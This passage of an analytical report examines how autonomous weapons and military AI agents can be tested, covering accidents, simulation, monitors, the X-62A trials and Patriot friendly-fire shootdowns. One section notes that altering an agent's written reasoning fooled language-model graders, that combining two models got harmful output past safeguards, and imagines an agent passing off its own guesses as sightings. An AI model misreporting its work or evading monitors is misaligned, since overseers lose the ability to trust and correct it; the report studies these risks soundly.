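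A weapon can also pass a test for the wrong reason. A munition that dives on the right tank because it recognises the field rather than the tank will pass. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving what is there, reasoning about it and selecting an action. When a trial goes wrong, testers cannot tell from the outcome alone which of these steps failed, or whether the sensor had failed beforehand.

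Sparrow and colleagues illustrate this with two car crashes. A Tesla on autopilot ran into a stationary fire engine at 60 miles per hour, and a self-driving Uber car under test killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road at night. The investigations were still open when they wrote in 2018. They ask whether the hardware failed, the software was defective, or the car did what its designers had chosen. The last possibility is a problem for testers. A car that braked hard for every uncertain shape would be undriveable, so "it should have stopped" is not a usable requirement until somebody decides how many needless stops to accept. The same problem arises with a munition that holds back whenever it is in doubt.

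The more judgement a weapon is given, the harder it is to test. Testers can score nearly every trial of a weapon that only has to recognise a vehicle. To score one that weighs a target's value against the danger to civilians, they would first have to agree on a numerical scale, which armies have not needed while officers made the decision.

### Accidents with no single cause

A munition is a collection of parts that operates among other machines, although the trials in the previous section treated it as one object that either works or fails. Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents even if every part is well made and every operator careful. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that there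 is no slack between the parts, so trouble in one spreads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening and step in. Perrow calls the resulting accidents "normal" because they arise from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

His best-known case, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag on the control panel covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor shut itself down, but its core was still hot and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light also failed. This all took 13 seconds. In a control room with some 2,000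 alarms, the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. A third of the water in the core escaped.

Each of these faults was simple, and an inspector might have caught any of them, but the combination would have been much harder to find. A machine with 30 parts that can each fail has 30 single failures to test, 435 possible pairs of failures, and 142,506 possible sets of five. About five faults came together at Three Mile Island.

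Taken literally, the claim that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period is weak, because it is true of anything that can fail and leaves the length of that period unspecified. Scharre acknowledges that nuclear power and space flight have become safer since the 1970s. The theory is more useful for interpreting test results. If engineers test the seeker, the data link and the friend-or-foe receiver separately and find no faults, they still know little about what happens when two of them are slightly degraded at the same time.

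UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) applies Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, many of which would probably be complex and tightly coupled. It adds that interactions can form feedback loops that operators cannot observe and may not know exist. UNIDIR doubts that pairing people with machines is enough to prevent accidents, because the person may be struggling to understand what the system is doing just when there is least time.

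Machines can also interact with machines that belong to other owners. On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. In Scharre's account, the official report by two US financial regulators blamed an automated program that was selling a large holding. Such a sale would normally take several hours, but this one took 20 minutes because nobody had set the program to take account of price or time. High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell faster than people can follow, reacted to the sale, and prices collapsed.

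Outside researchers disputed that explanation. In April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market with high-frequency algorithms. The head of enforcement at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one of the regulators behind the original report, said that the trader was "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions for the crash. Independent studies point to several causes acting together. These accounts are partly compatible, and Scharre concludes only that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

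The disagreement matters for weapons because it is about what kind of failure occurred. According to the official report, programs that nobody had designed to do harm triggered one another, while according to the prosecutors, somebody exploited the programs' predictable behaviour. A trading firm could not have found either problem by testing its own program alone, because competitors do not share their algorithms, and neither do enemies. Investigators were still arguing five years later about what had happened in a peacetime market, so an army that loses aircraft to its own weapons in the first week of a war can't expect a clear explanation by the second week.

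Regulators responded with automatic halts to trading when prices fall too fast. Smaller flash crashes continued, and on one day in August 2015 more than 1,000 of these halts took effect. Nobody has the authority to halt a war in this way. UNIDIR lists a "flash war", in which opposing systems inadvertently set each other off, among the possible causes of failure. The comparison with markets is still an analogy, since missiles take longer to move than sell orders and weapons run out of ammunition.

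### Language-model agents at headquarters

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. These agents are software built around a language model. They plan their own steps, use other programs as tools, keep a memory and hand tasks to other agents. Agent Network can influence where commanders send weapons and what they believe is there, even though it doesn't fire the weapons itself, and no test of the munition covers that influence.

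The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone knows how to do it for AI agents. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They found eight assumptions, all of which are less reliable when that system is an AI agent.

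| What testers assume | Why it is doubtful for an agent |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent puts together new actions as it works |
| They know what the inputs will be | The agent chooses which sources to consult |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools | It can gain tools and further agents after approval |
| Repeated trials are comparable | Each step affects the next, so small differences grow |
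| Results stay valid until someone changes the system | Its memory changes its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text that no specification covers |
| A person can supervise it | There is more to watch, less time, and behaviour that is harder to predict |

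In one of their imagined cases, an agent tracks nearby ships for a naval task group. When one officer hands over to the next, the agent passes on its own earlier guesses along with actual sightings, without distinguishing them. The test results are out of date, but nobody orders a new test because the version number hasn't changed. In another case, an agent changes a unit's priorities. It may have taken account of new intelligence or misread what the commander wanted. The output looks the same either way, which is a harder form of the scoring problem.

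Richard and colleagues think that no test record can support a broad claim such as "this system is reliable". They propose a narrower claim, in which testers approve an agent for one stated role under stated conditions. Testers would grade every step the agent took as well as its final answer, and run the same task many times to measure how much the results vary. A separate program would check the most consequential actions against fixed rules and block any that broke them. Monitoring would continue in service, and each piece of test evidence would have an expiry date and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty.

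Much of what this plan needs does not exist yet. There is no agreed criterion for telling drift from a sensible change of priorities, and nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new test or withdrawal from service. Richard and colleagues do not assess whether a person can supervise such a system, which would take experiments on people and a measured baseline of the agent's normal behaviour.

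A second language model could grade the agent's steps when human graders are scarce, but in the studies that Richard and colleagues cite, no such grader did well on every type of task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning changed the verdicts. Altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the graders' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these graders to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

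Their case rests mainly on reasoning from documents and a dozen interviews. They ran no tests, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps. One experiment they cite gives some support to the doubt about testing parts separately. An attacker who combined two language models got harmful output 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than the ordinary work of a headquarters, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system is safe if each of its parts is safe.

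### Where there is less to go wrong

A defender of autonomous weapons could reply that most of these problems arise with complicated machines in complicated places. Sparrow and colleagues partly agree, saying that systems that compare a reading with a threshold or combine a few sensors, such as anti-lock brakes, pose no new problem for testers. Scharre thinks militaries could already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited settings, such as undersea, where there are no civilians, as long as they tightly limit where and when the weapon can operate.

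Distribution shift is a smaller problem in these settings. Suppose a weapon recognises a radar by three measured properties of its signal. If testers divide each property into 20 bands, a simulator can run all 8,000 combinations, which would be impossible with camera images. Open water also has fewer backgrounds for a weapon to learn by mistake in place of the target, and fewer harmless objects to hit. Some shift remains, because sound travels differently in warm and cold water and merchant ships carry radars too. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote *Known Unknowns*, similarly warns in Popular Science about weapons meant to attack only other machines. Incomplete data about a building could still lead such a weapon to target the people inside.

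Scoring also becomes easier. Testers can establish whether the object was an enemy radar, and with no civilians nearby there is little to weigh against the attack. But they still cannot score whether it was the right moment to attack. Scharre imagines an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis and attacking a real enemy target before anyone has decided to start a war.

A torpedo or a radar-seeking missile doesn't need a language-model agent on board, so the doubts about such agents mostly don't apply. They would apply if an agent at headquarters set the area of sea in which the torpedo may search for targets.

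A weapon that relies on fewer cues is easier to test, but enemy adaptation remains a problem and may get worse, because the cues are also easier for an enemy to learn and imitate. Scharre's point about behavioural hacking applies most directly to systems whose behaviour outsiders can predict.

Giving a weapon fewer parts reduces the interactions inside it, but not its interactions with other weapons. When two navies' autonomous vessels meet, those interactions can be complex even on an empty sea. Each vessel may have passed every test its own navy could devise, but neither navy has the other's software to test against.

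## What can be done to learn more from limited testing?

Testers cannot fly the munition in every condition or against an enemy's secret software, but they can learn from more than the pass-or-fail results of live flights. They can also simulate flights, choose the live ones more carefully, prove some properties mathematically and keep collecting data after the weapon enters service.

The current official American account of these methods is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). The Department starts from the view that no single method gives enough evidence, because each one trades coverage against accuracy. A simulation can cover a huge number of situations only by simplifying them, while a realistic field trial costs too much to repeat often. It therefore recommends alternating between the two:

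1. Testers help write the requirements, which state what the machine must decide, under what conditions, and how to tell a good decision from a bad one.
2. They test one learned component, such as the target recogniser and its camera, in large batches of simulated runs.
3. They look for conditions in which the component is neither sure to succeed nor sure to fail, and run a few realistic trials there.
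4. If the realistic trials disagree with the simulation, engineers correct the simulation and repeat the batch.
5. The team adds components and conditions and repeats the cycle until it is testing the whole weapon.
6. It combines the results into an argument for the official who certifies the weapon, and keeps checking in service that the argument still holds.

The Department acknowledges several obstacles. It estimates that weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action could combine in billions or trillions of ways. It also says that requirements are often vague or untestable, data on foreign forces are scarce, and measures of how well people and machines work together are immature. It does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

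### Simulation, and how to test the simulator

In a good simulation, the munition's actual software receives computer-generated pictures and decides whether to dive. If the software can run faster than real time, a computer cluster can simulate more missions in a night than a test range could fly in decades. Some decision software runs only in real time, which removes much of this advantage.

A million simulated flights would give a precise failure rate for the simulated world, but the real rate could be quite different. Counting failures in live flights is a poor way to check the simulated rate. If the simulator predicts 1 wrongful engagement in 10,000 flights, 300 live flights will probably contain none. But if the true rate were ten times worse, at 1 in 1,000, there would still be about a three-in-four chance of seeing none.

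Testers learn more by comparing simulated and live results on something that every flight produces, such as the recogniser's score. The Department of Defense wants them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose simulated friendly tanks score 0.5 for "enemy tank" on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The munition's threshold of 0.9 is four standard deviations above that average, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a friendly tank will cross it about once in 30,000 passes. If live passes give the same average but a standard deviation of 0.16, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations away, and a friendly tank will cross it about once in 160 passes. A few dozen live passes could reveal the wider spread, even though probably none would end in a wrongful dive. The estimate of 1 in 160 is still rough, because it assumes that the bell curve holds far from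 the average, where there are few data.

This comparison is possible only if the weapon records its internal scores and the testers can read them. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, expect some contractors to see such recording as an attempt to obtain trade secrets. Porter and colleagues report that the makers of several systems have already imposed proprietary restrictions that kept testers from seeing how otherwise transparent software worked. They want the Pentagon to buy the rights to the decision software along with the weapon.

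Testers can also combine simulation with live flight. In what the Pentagon calls live, virtual and constructive testing, a real munition might fly over a range while an officer in a simulator drives a friendly tank and a computer controls an enemy column. This tests the real airframe, radio link and operators in a situation that would be too crowded or dangerous to stage. But if engineers feed the simulated tanks straight into the munition's software, bypassing its camera, the trial does not show whether the camera would have seen them clearly.

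The Department describes simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much, but elsewhere in the guidebook it credits simulation with addressing "all operational conditions and edge cases". Simulation can address only the conditions that someone has thought to include and has modelled well.

### Choosing which trials to run

Experimental design is the branch of statistics for getting the most information from a small set of trials. Suppose ten conditions matter and each has two settings, such as snow or no snow. There are 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen flights can include every possible pair of settings. If a fault appears whenever two particular settings coincide, it will appear in at least one of those six flights. A fault that needs three settings together may not appear, because six flights can include at most 720 of the 960 possible sets of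 three.

Tate and Sparrow use car tyres to explain when a small set of trials is enough. Engineers can't test a tyre on every combination of road surface, temperature, moisture and bend, but they know from physics which of these matter and how grip changes between the tested conditions, so they can predict its grip in conditions they haven't tested. Tate and Sparrow doubt that testers can do the same for autonomous systems. Testers don't know which inputs the software relies on, there may be too many of them, and performance may change abruptly where nobody expected it. For example, some radar-image networks recognised vehicles partly by the ground around them, so a tester who varied only the vehicle, the angle and the weather would have left out an input that mattered.

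Tate and Sparrow conclude that testers need tools that guide tests towards likely failures. One such tool simulates a pass over a friendly tank that scores 0.6. It moves the sun slightly, keeps the change if the score rises, and continues adjusting conditions until the score passes 0.9 or stops rising. Other tools look for conditions where a small change greatly alters the output, since live trials are most informative there. Random sampling would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of hitting a fault that appears in one condition in 10,000. A guided search might find the fault in a few hundred runs, but it could miss it entirely if the score does not rise gradually towards it. It can find only faults that the simulator reproduces.

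A guided search does not measure a failure rate. Forty failures in 1,000 runs does not mean a 4% failure rate, because the program was looking for failures. If it finds none, the weapon may still have faults. Tate and Sparrow point out that this limitation matters more for an autonomous weapon than for a rifle. An army manages the risk that a soldier will shoot a civilian by screening and training soldiers, not by relying on the rifle's designers. The designers of an autonomous weapon have to prevent such shootings themselves, and they have to persuade outsiders that unidentified catastrophic faults are extremely rare.

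People can also search for failures by forming a red team, which plays the enemy and attacks the software directly. Porter and colleagues suggest timing how quickly engineers can counter a new trick, to see whether they are faster than an enemy inventing the next one. That seems more useful than checking the weapon against a fixed list of tricks, since a real enemy will use tricks that aren't on the list.

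Engineers can also look for hazards on paper. In a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, they draw a diagram of who controls what. For each command, they then ask what would happen if it did not come, came when it should not, came too early or too late, or lasted for the wrong length of time. The Department of Defense describes a team that did this before the test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software, and made 49 changes to the test procedures. The method gives no probabilities, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill.

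### Proving things about the small parts

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a design obeys a written rule in every case the rule covers. In one technique, model checking, engineers build a simplified model of the software, and a program checks every state the model can reach. The rule for the munition might be that it never starts a dive after receiving an abort command. The program would try every order of events, including some that might never occur in 300 test flights, such as an abort command arriving at the same instant as the score crosses 0.9.

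For that one rule, a proof is far stronger evidence than a clean test record. But it would not show that the radio will pick up the abort command through jamming, or that the finished software matches the model. A proof also could not cover tank recognition, which no written rule can specify. The Department lists similar limits, saying that the computation can become too large for complex systems and that the method suits some parts of an autonomous system badly, especially those that interact with the physical world in complicated ways.

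Engineers could retrain the recogniser without proving the abort rule again if they kept the abort logic separate from the rest of the software. The Department calls this code isolation and expects it to allow lighter testing of changes to noncritical software. In a munition, however, the recogniser is critical, so each retrained version would still need new trials.

### A monitor that can take over

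A run-time monitor watches the learned software while it operates and overrides it before it crosses a safety limit. The monitor follows fixed rules and is simple enough for engineers to verify, so safety no longer depends entirely on software they cannot verify.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) explains how such a monitor can work. The monitor calculates where the aircraft would go if a simple backup controller took over. It leaves the main controller's commands unchanged as long as the backup could still bring the aircraft to a safe state without a collision or a boundary violation, and changes them as the backup gets close to being unable to do so. The method's mathematical guarantee applies to a model of how the aircraft flies, so the researchers also ran the monitor on a more detailed simulation of the X-62A, a modified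 F-16 fighter used for experiments, flown by a neural network. They tuned the monitor's settings to keep this simulated aircraft within its limits.

A related monitor flew on the real X-62A in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the monitor completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. A human was flying, so these flights tested the monitor but not a learned pilot. Under the zero-failure bound, 14 successes are weak evidence that the monitor is reliable, so confidence in it has to rest mainly on the mathematics.

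A monitor on the munition could enforce any limit that a simple rule can express, such as a limit on position, altitude or time since launch. Like a hard-coded boundary, it could not stop the munition from mistaking a friendly tank for an enemy one. The Department says officials can accept weaker evidence about a system that carries a validated monitor. This is reasonable for hazards such as leaving the search area, but not for misidentification. The monitor also needs its own testing, and the Department acknowledges that a safety boundary is hard to define when it depends on many variables.

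### Putting the evidence into one argument

Someone has to judge what the simulation results, live flights, proofs and list of hazards show together. An assurance case is a written argument that connects each claim about the weapon to the evidence for it. The team starts with a claim about the whole weapon and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

For the munition, the main claim might be that it attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements, in daylight over open farmland. This depends on at least four narrower claims:

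- The recogniser can tell the listed vehicles apart, for which the evidence is simulated and live trials.
- The simulator reproduces what the camera sees, for which the evidence is the comparison of scores.
- The munition stays inside its assigned area, for which the evidence is a proof and tests of the navigation system.
- Conditions in use match the tested ones, for which the evidence is intelligence about the terrain and the enemy's equipment.

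The team must also list possible objections, which specialists call defeaters. If the enemy has started covering tanks with a new kind of netting, that is an objection to the last claim. The team must then either show that the netting makes no difference or narrow the main claim to exclude it.

Writing the argument down makes it easier to see where evidence is missing, but it adds no evidence. It can also show how doubts accumulate. If the main claim depends on all four narrower claims, and the team is 95% confident in each one independently, it should be only about 81% confident that all four are true. Real doubts are rarely independent or easy to express as a number, and the Department says overall confidence is hard to assess. A team that wants its weapon approved may stop looking for objections too early, so someone outside the team should look for them as well.

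### Releasing the weapon in stages

The Department of Defense accepts that testing will often be incomplete when a weapon enters service, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends that testing continue afterwards, with automatic data recording, reports from users, and red teams that try to make the weapon fail.

A failure in ordinary software illustrates why this is necessary. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, describes six American F-22 fighters that were crossing the Pacific in February 2007. At the international date line their computers crashed, and the aircraft lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications. They got home, and engineers soon fixed the software. All six aircraft had the same fault, and testers had evidently missed the condition that triggered it. Because the fighters had pilots aboard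 and were not in combat, the air force learned of the fault without losing any aircraft, which might not have been the case in a war.

Porter and colleagues suggest treating a weapon that is hard to certify like a junior doctor. The developers train it in all its tasks, but the military at first lets it do only the least risky ones, under supervision. Meanwhile, the weapon records what it would have done if allowed to do more. As the record improves, the military permits riskier tasks and reduces the supervision.

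The munition could start in semi-autonomous operation, with the software logging its decision before the operator decides. If operators refused 3,000 proposed targets and the software would not have attacked any of them, the zero-failure bound would suggest that it attacks fewer than 1 in 1,000 objects of that kind. That is far more evidence than a test range could supply, but sometimes the operator and the software will both be wrong, and the log will record this as agreement. The enemy also has no reason yet to exploit the software's mistakes, because a person still approves every attack.

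Porter and colleagues also want recording equipment built into weapons from the start, so that testers can collect data from exercises as well as operations. During an exercise, a munition can score every vehicle it passes without attacking any. This would partly make up for the lack of a combat record in peacetime. In war, the munition would have to transmit its data before impact, which is difficult under jamming. The Department notes that its own policies do not always support continuous testing and that contracts may not provide for it.

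Staged release assumes that the weapon changes only when engineers change it. The Department says that if the software keeps learning in service, any test result describes it only as it was when tested. The software may drift away from the tested behaviour or lose an ability it rarely uses.

### The X-62A trials

The X-62A programme used several of these methods together. According to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), an announcement from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, learned software went from flying simulated F-16s to flying the real X-62A in less than three years. Its first flights were in early December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024), drawing on a Department of Defense update, reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023. Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, gives the same total and says the team changed more than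 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across them, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Maryann Karlen, deputy commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, says the flights built up from defensive manoeuvres to offensive ones, and then to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, they were little more than a second from collision.

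Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the learned software. Edwards Air Force Base said they did not have to do so during the dogfights, but its statement does not cover the rest of the 21 flights. It also does not cover the aircraft's other layer of protection, its "safety trips", which are automatic limits that protect it from bad commands. Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the trips worked so well that every test counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal flying in an F-16. He still called the software agents "completely unproven robots".

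The programme looks successful as a way of testing. Because of the safety trips, an agent could fly before anyone had shown that it was reliable. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says that engineers could update an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours. The flights also tested the simulator. According to TweakReviews, a technology website, DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said that the first flights caused no major problems but gave somewhat different results from the simulations.

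The trials provide much less evidence about reliability. Because the software changed so much, the 21 flights were not 21 trials of the same system. Even if they had been, and no pilot had intervened in any of them, the failure rate could still have been as high as 13% per flight.

The X-62A flights provide even less evidence about combat. In Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), Hefron explains that the main question was whether the software could fly the aircraft safely. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A leaves out real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries and any mission other than air-to-air combat. The official accounts describe duels with a known opponent, so the software did not have to tell an enemy from a friend or an airliner. The flights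 therefore cannot be used to estimate the rate of wrongful engagements. The 2025 paper adds that flying the X-62A is too expensive and slow to keep up with the Air Force's plan for more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft.

### The strongest claim that testing can support

Together, these methods can at most justify a claim that a weapon performs acceptably within a stated operating envelope, given stated assumptions. For the munition, the claim might be that version 4 of the software, used in daylight over open farmland against the vehicle types on an attached list, attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 100 engagements, with 95% confidence. This assumes that the trials represent those conditions, that the simulator reproduces what the camera sees, and that the enemy has not found a way to deceive the recogniser. If the army retrains the software or the enemy changes its camouflage,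 testers have to establish the claim again.

It is easiest to stay within a test envelope when the testers control all the conditions that define it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly as a wingman. The test would be limited to two aircraft in formation, clear weather, a fixed band of altitudes and scenarios planned in advance, with a safety pilot ready to take control at any time. A commander can choose where and when to launch a munition, but cannot control the weather an hour later or which vehicles come down the road.

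The munition could in principle warn its operator, or hold its fire, when it leaves its operating envelope. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose such warnings, along with a safety margin around the expected conditions. But they call the validation of operating envelopes an open research question and caution that the edge of an envelope may be hard to detect. The munition can use a clock to determine that it is dark, but it may have no way to detect that a vehicle is of a type missing from its list.

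Troops may also deliberately use a weapon outside its envelope. The Department cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out new techniques for doing so with the GBU-12. They could adapt because people were guiding the bomb and could judge whether the new method was working. If troops use an autonomous weapon in a new way, the software has to adjust, and the existing test results do not show whether it can.

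## What happened when automated weapons and warning systems failed?

Unlike a crew steering a bomb by camera, who can see where it is heading, an air-defence crew usually sees only a computer's interpretation of radar signals and may have a minute or less to question it. Since the 1980s, crews in this position have shot down several friendly or civilian aircraft. In the best-documented case, the use of Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003, exercises had exposed much of the problem years earlier.

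### The Tornado

The Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them. Operators see the results as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review explains. To avoid hitting friendly aircraft, the battery also uses identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically.

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the second began its descent, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The Patriot crew approved the launch, and the missile killed both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises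 the RAF's inquiry, says that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide and complied with the rules of engagement.

The RAF's Board of Inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Programmers had written criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. It had passed a check before the engines started, but the Board found no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not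 see the wider air picture. The Board calls this lack of a direct link to headquarters "autonomous operation", but in the terms used here the launch was semi-autonomous, because a person approved it.

The Patriot's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF reply, so the icon and unanswered query that the crew checked were evidence the computer had already used. Their approval therefore added little as a check. Information from outside the battery could have helped, and the Board thought a crew with the wider picture would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on identifying false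 alarms.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, traced the error to the transponder. That explanation is correct but incomplete. The British list is more useful to anyone designing a fail-safe, because most of the other factors could also have been corrected before the war.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

Within days, another Patriot locked its radar onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy missile battery and fired on it, wrecking the radar but killing nobody. UPI (2003) cites a Washington Post report that the Patriot's crew had taken cover from artillery fire, leaving the battery in automatic firing mode. It is not known whether the battery would have fired, and the pilot is the only person known to have intervened.

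After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, a British commander assured his crews that the Americans had changed the system's rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". According to Scharre, Patriot batteries stayed on standby so that their computers could not start an engagement on their own. On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back from a mission near Karbala. He radioed that he could see two missiles and was killed six seconds later.

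There are two accounts of how this happened. In Scharre's, based partly on correspondence with John Hawley of the Army Research Laboratory, the Patriot displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for it. But the battery was in auto-fire mode, which the operator either did not know or had forgotten, so it fired as soon as it was ready. The missile may then have homed in on the F/A-18 because it was nearby. If this is right, then even with the precaution introduced after the Tornado shootdown, the crew could cause an unintended launch by changing one switch.

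The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. Central Command did not explain how so many people mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile.

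Scharre's and Central Command's accounts disagree about whether anybody decided to fire. If Scharre's is right, a clearer display of the firing mode might have saved White. According to Central Command, several people considered the target and all of them misjudged it. They treated the two batteries' reports as independent confirmation, although the batteries were of the same type and could have made the same error for the same reason.

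Afterwards, commanders barred crews from using the fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the simpler, unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

### What exercises had already shown

Some of these problems had already appeared in tests. UPI describes a 1988 exercise, Green Flag, in which the organisers jammed radios and IFF (identification friend or foe). When friendly fighters strayed into the zones reserved for missiles, Patriot crews "fired on" them half the time. With IFF working, they did so 6% of the time. In an August 1993 test, the military put friendly aircraft and air defences into the same crowded airspace, and the National Research Council later called the results "disturbing".

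By 1995, simulation specialists had proposed that crews wait 60 seconds before firing. In their simulations, friendly aircraft strayed from their assigned paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile aircraft for at least 90. Waiting made crews 86% less likely to hit a friendly aircraft and let no more enemies through. This is a good rule for targets the computer labels as aircraft, but it would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that fired thought a missile was coming at them and had only about a minute in total.

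The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that the encrypted mode of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system had "performed very poorly" in the 2003 Iraq war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Crew training was also a problem. In a briefing quoted by Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the army said that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied.

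The exercises did not give a failure rate for this war, and measuring one in advance would have been very hard. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. By the zero-failure formula, testers would have needed more than 60,000 trials without a failure to rule out such a rate. But the two shootdowns were 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a share that army investigators called unacceptable.

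The two figures differ so much because there were many friendly aircraft and few enemy missiles. The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missiles during the war. If the computer had mislabelled only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. A crew trained to trust the system would have had no reason to expect that. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for heavy missile attacks, where most warnings would be real. The Patriots' only air-defence task in Iraq was stopping missiles, and UPI reports that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war, so any aircraft they hit was bound to be friendly.

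### Were the operators in control?

Scharre concludes from these incidents that human approval failed, since people were in the loop and the Patriots still shot down two friendly aircraft. But he also concludes that people prevented more such errors, because they could see that something had gone wrong and halt the system. He thinks the F/A-18's circumstances were too unusual to recur, but the Tornado's could have come up repeatedly. In that case, a Patriot that nobody could stop might have kept shooting down friendly aircraft.

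In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and examined four that had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control has become meaningless in some targeting decisions because the speed and complexity of the system leave operators unable to deliberate. As designers have automated more tasks, operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and end up in "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

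Bode and Watts argue that meaningful control requires an operator to understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, to understand the situation, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's decision rather than over-trust it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. They had trained to trust the computer, had no view of the wider airspace, and had a minute to recheck evidence the computer had already used. Bode and Watts's account therefore describes the first shot better than the phrase "human in the loop" does.

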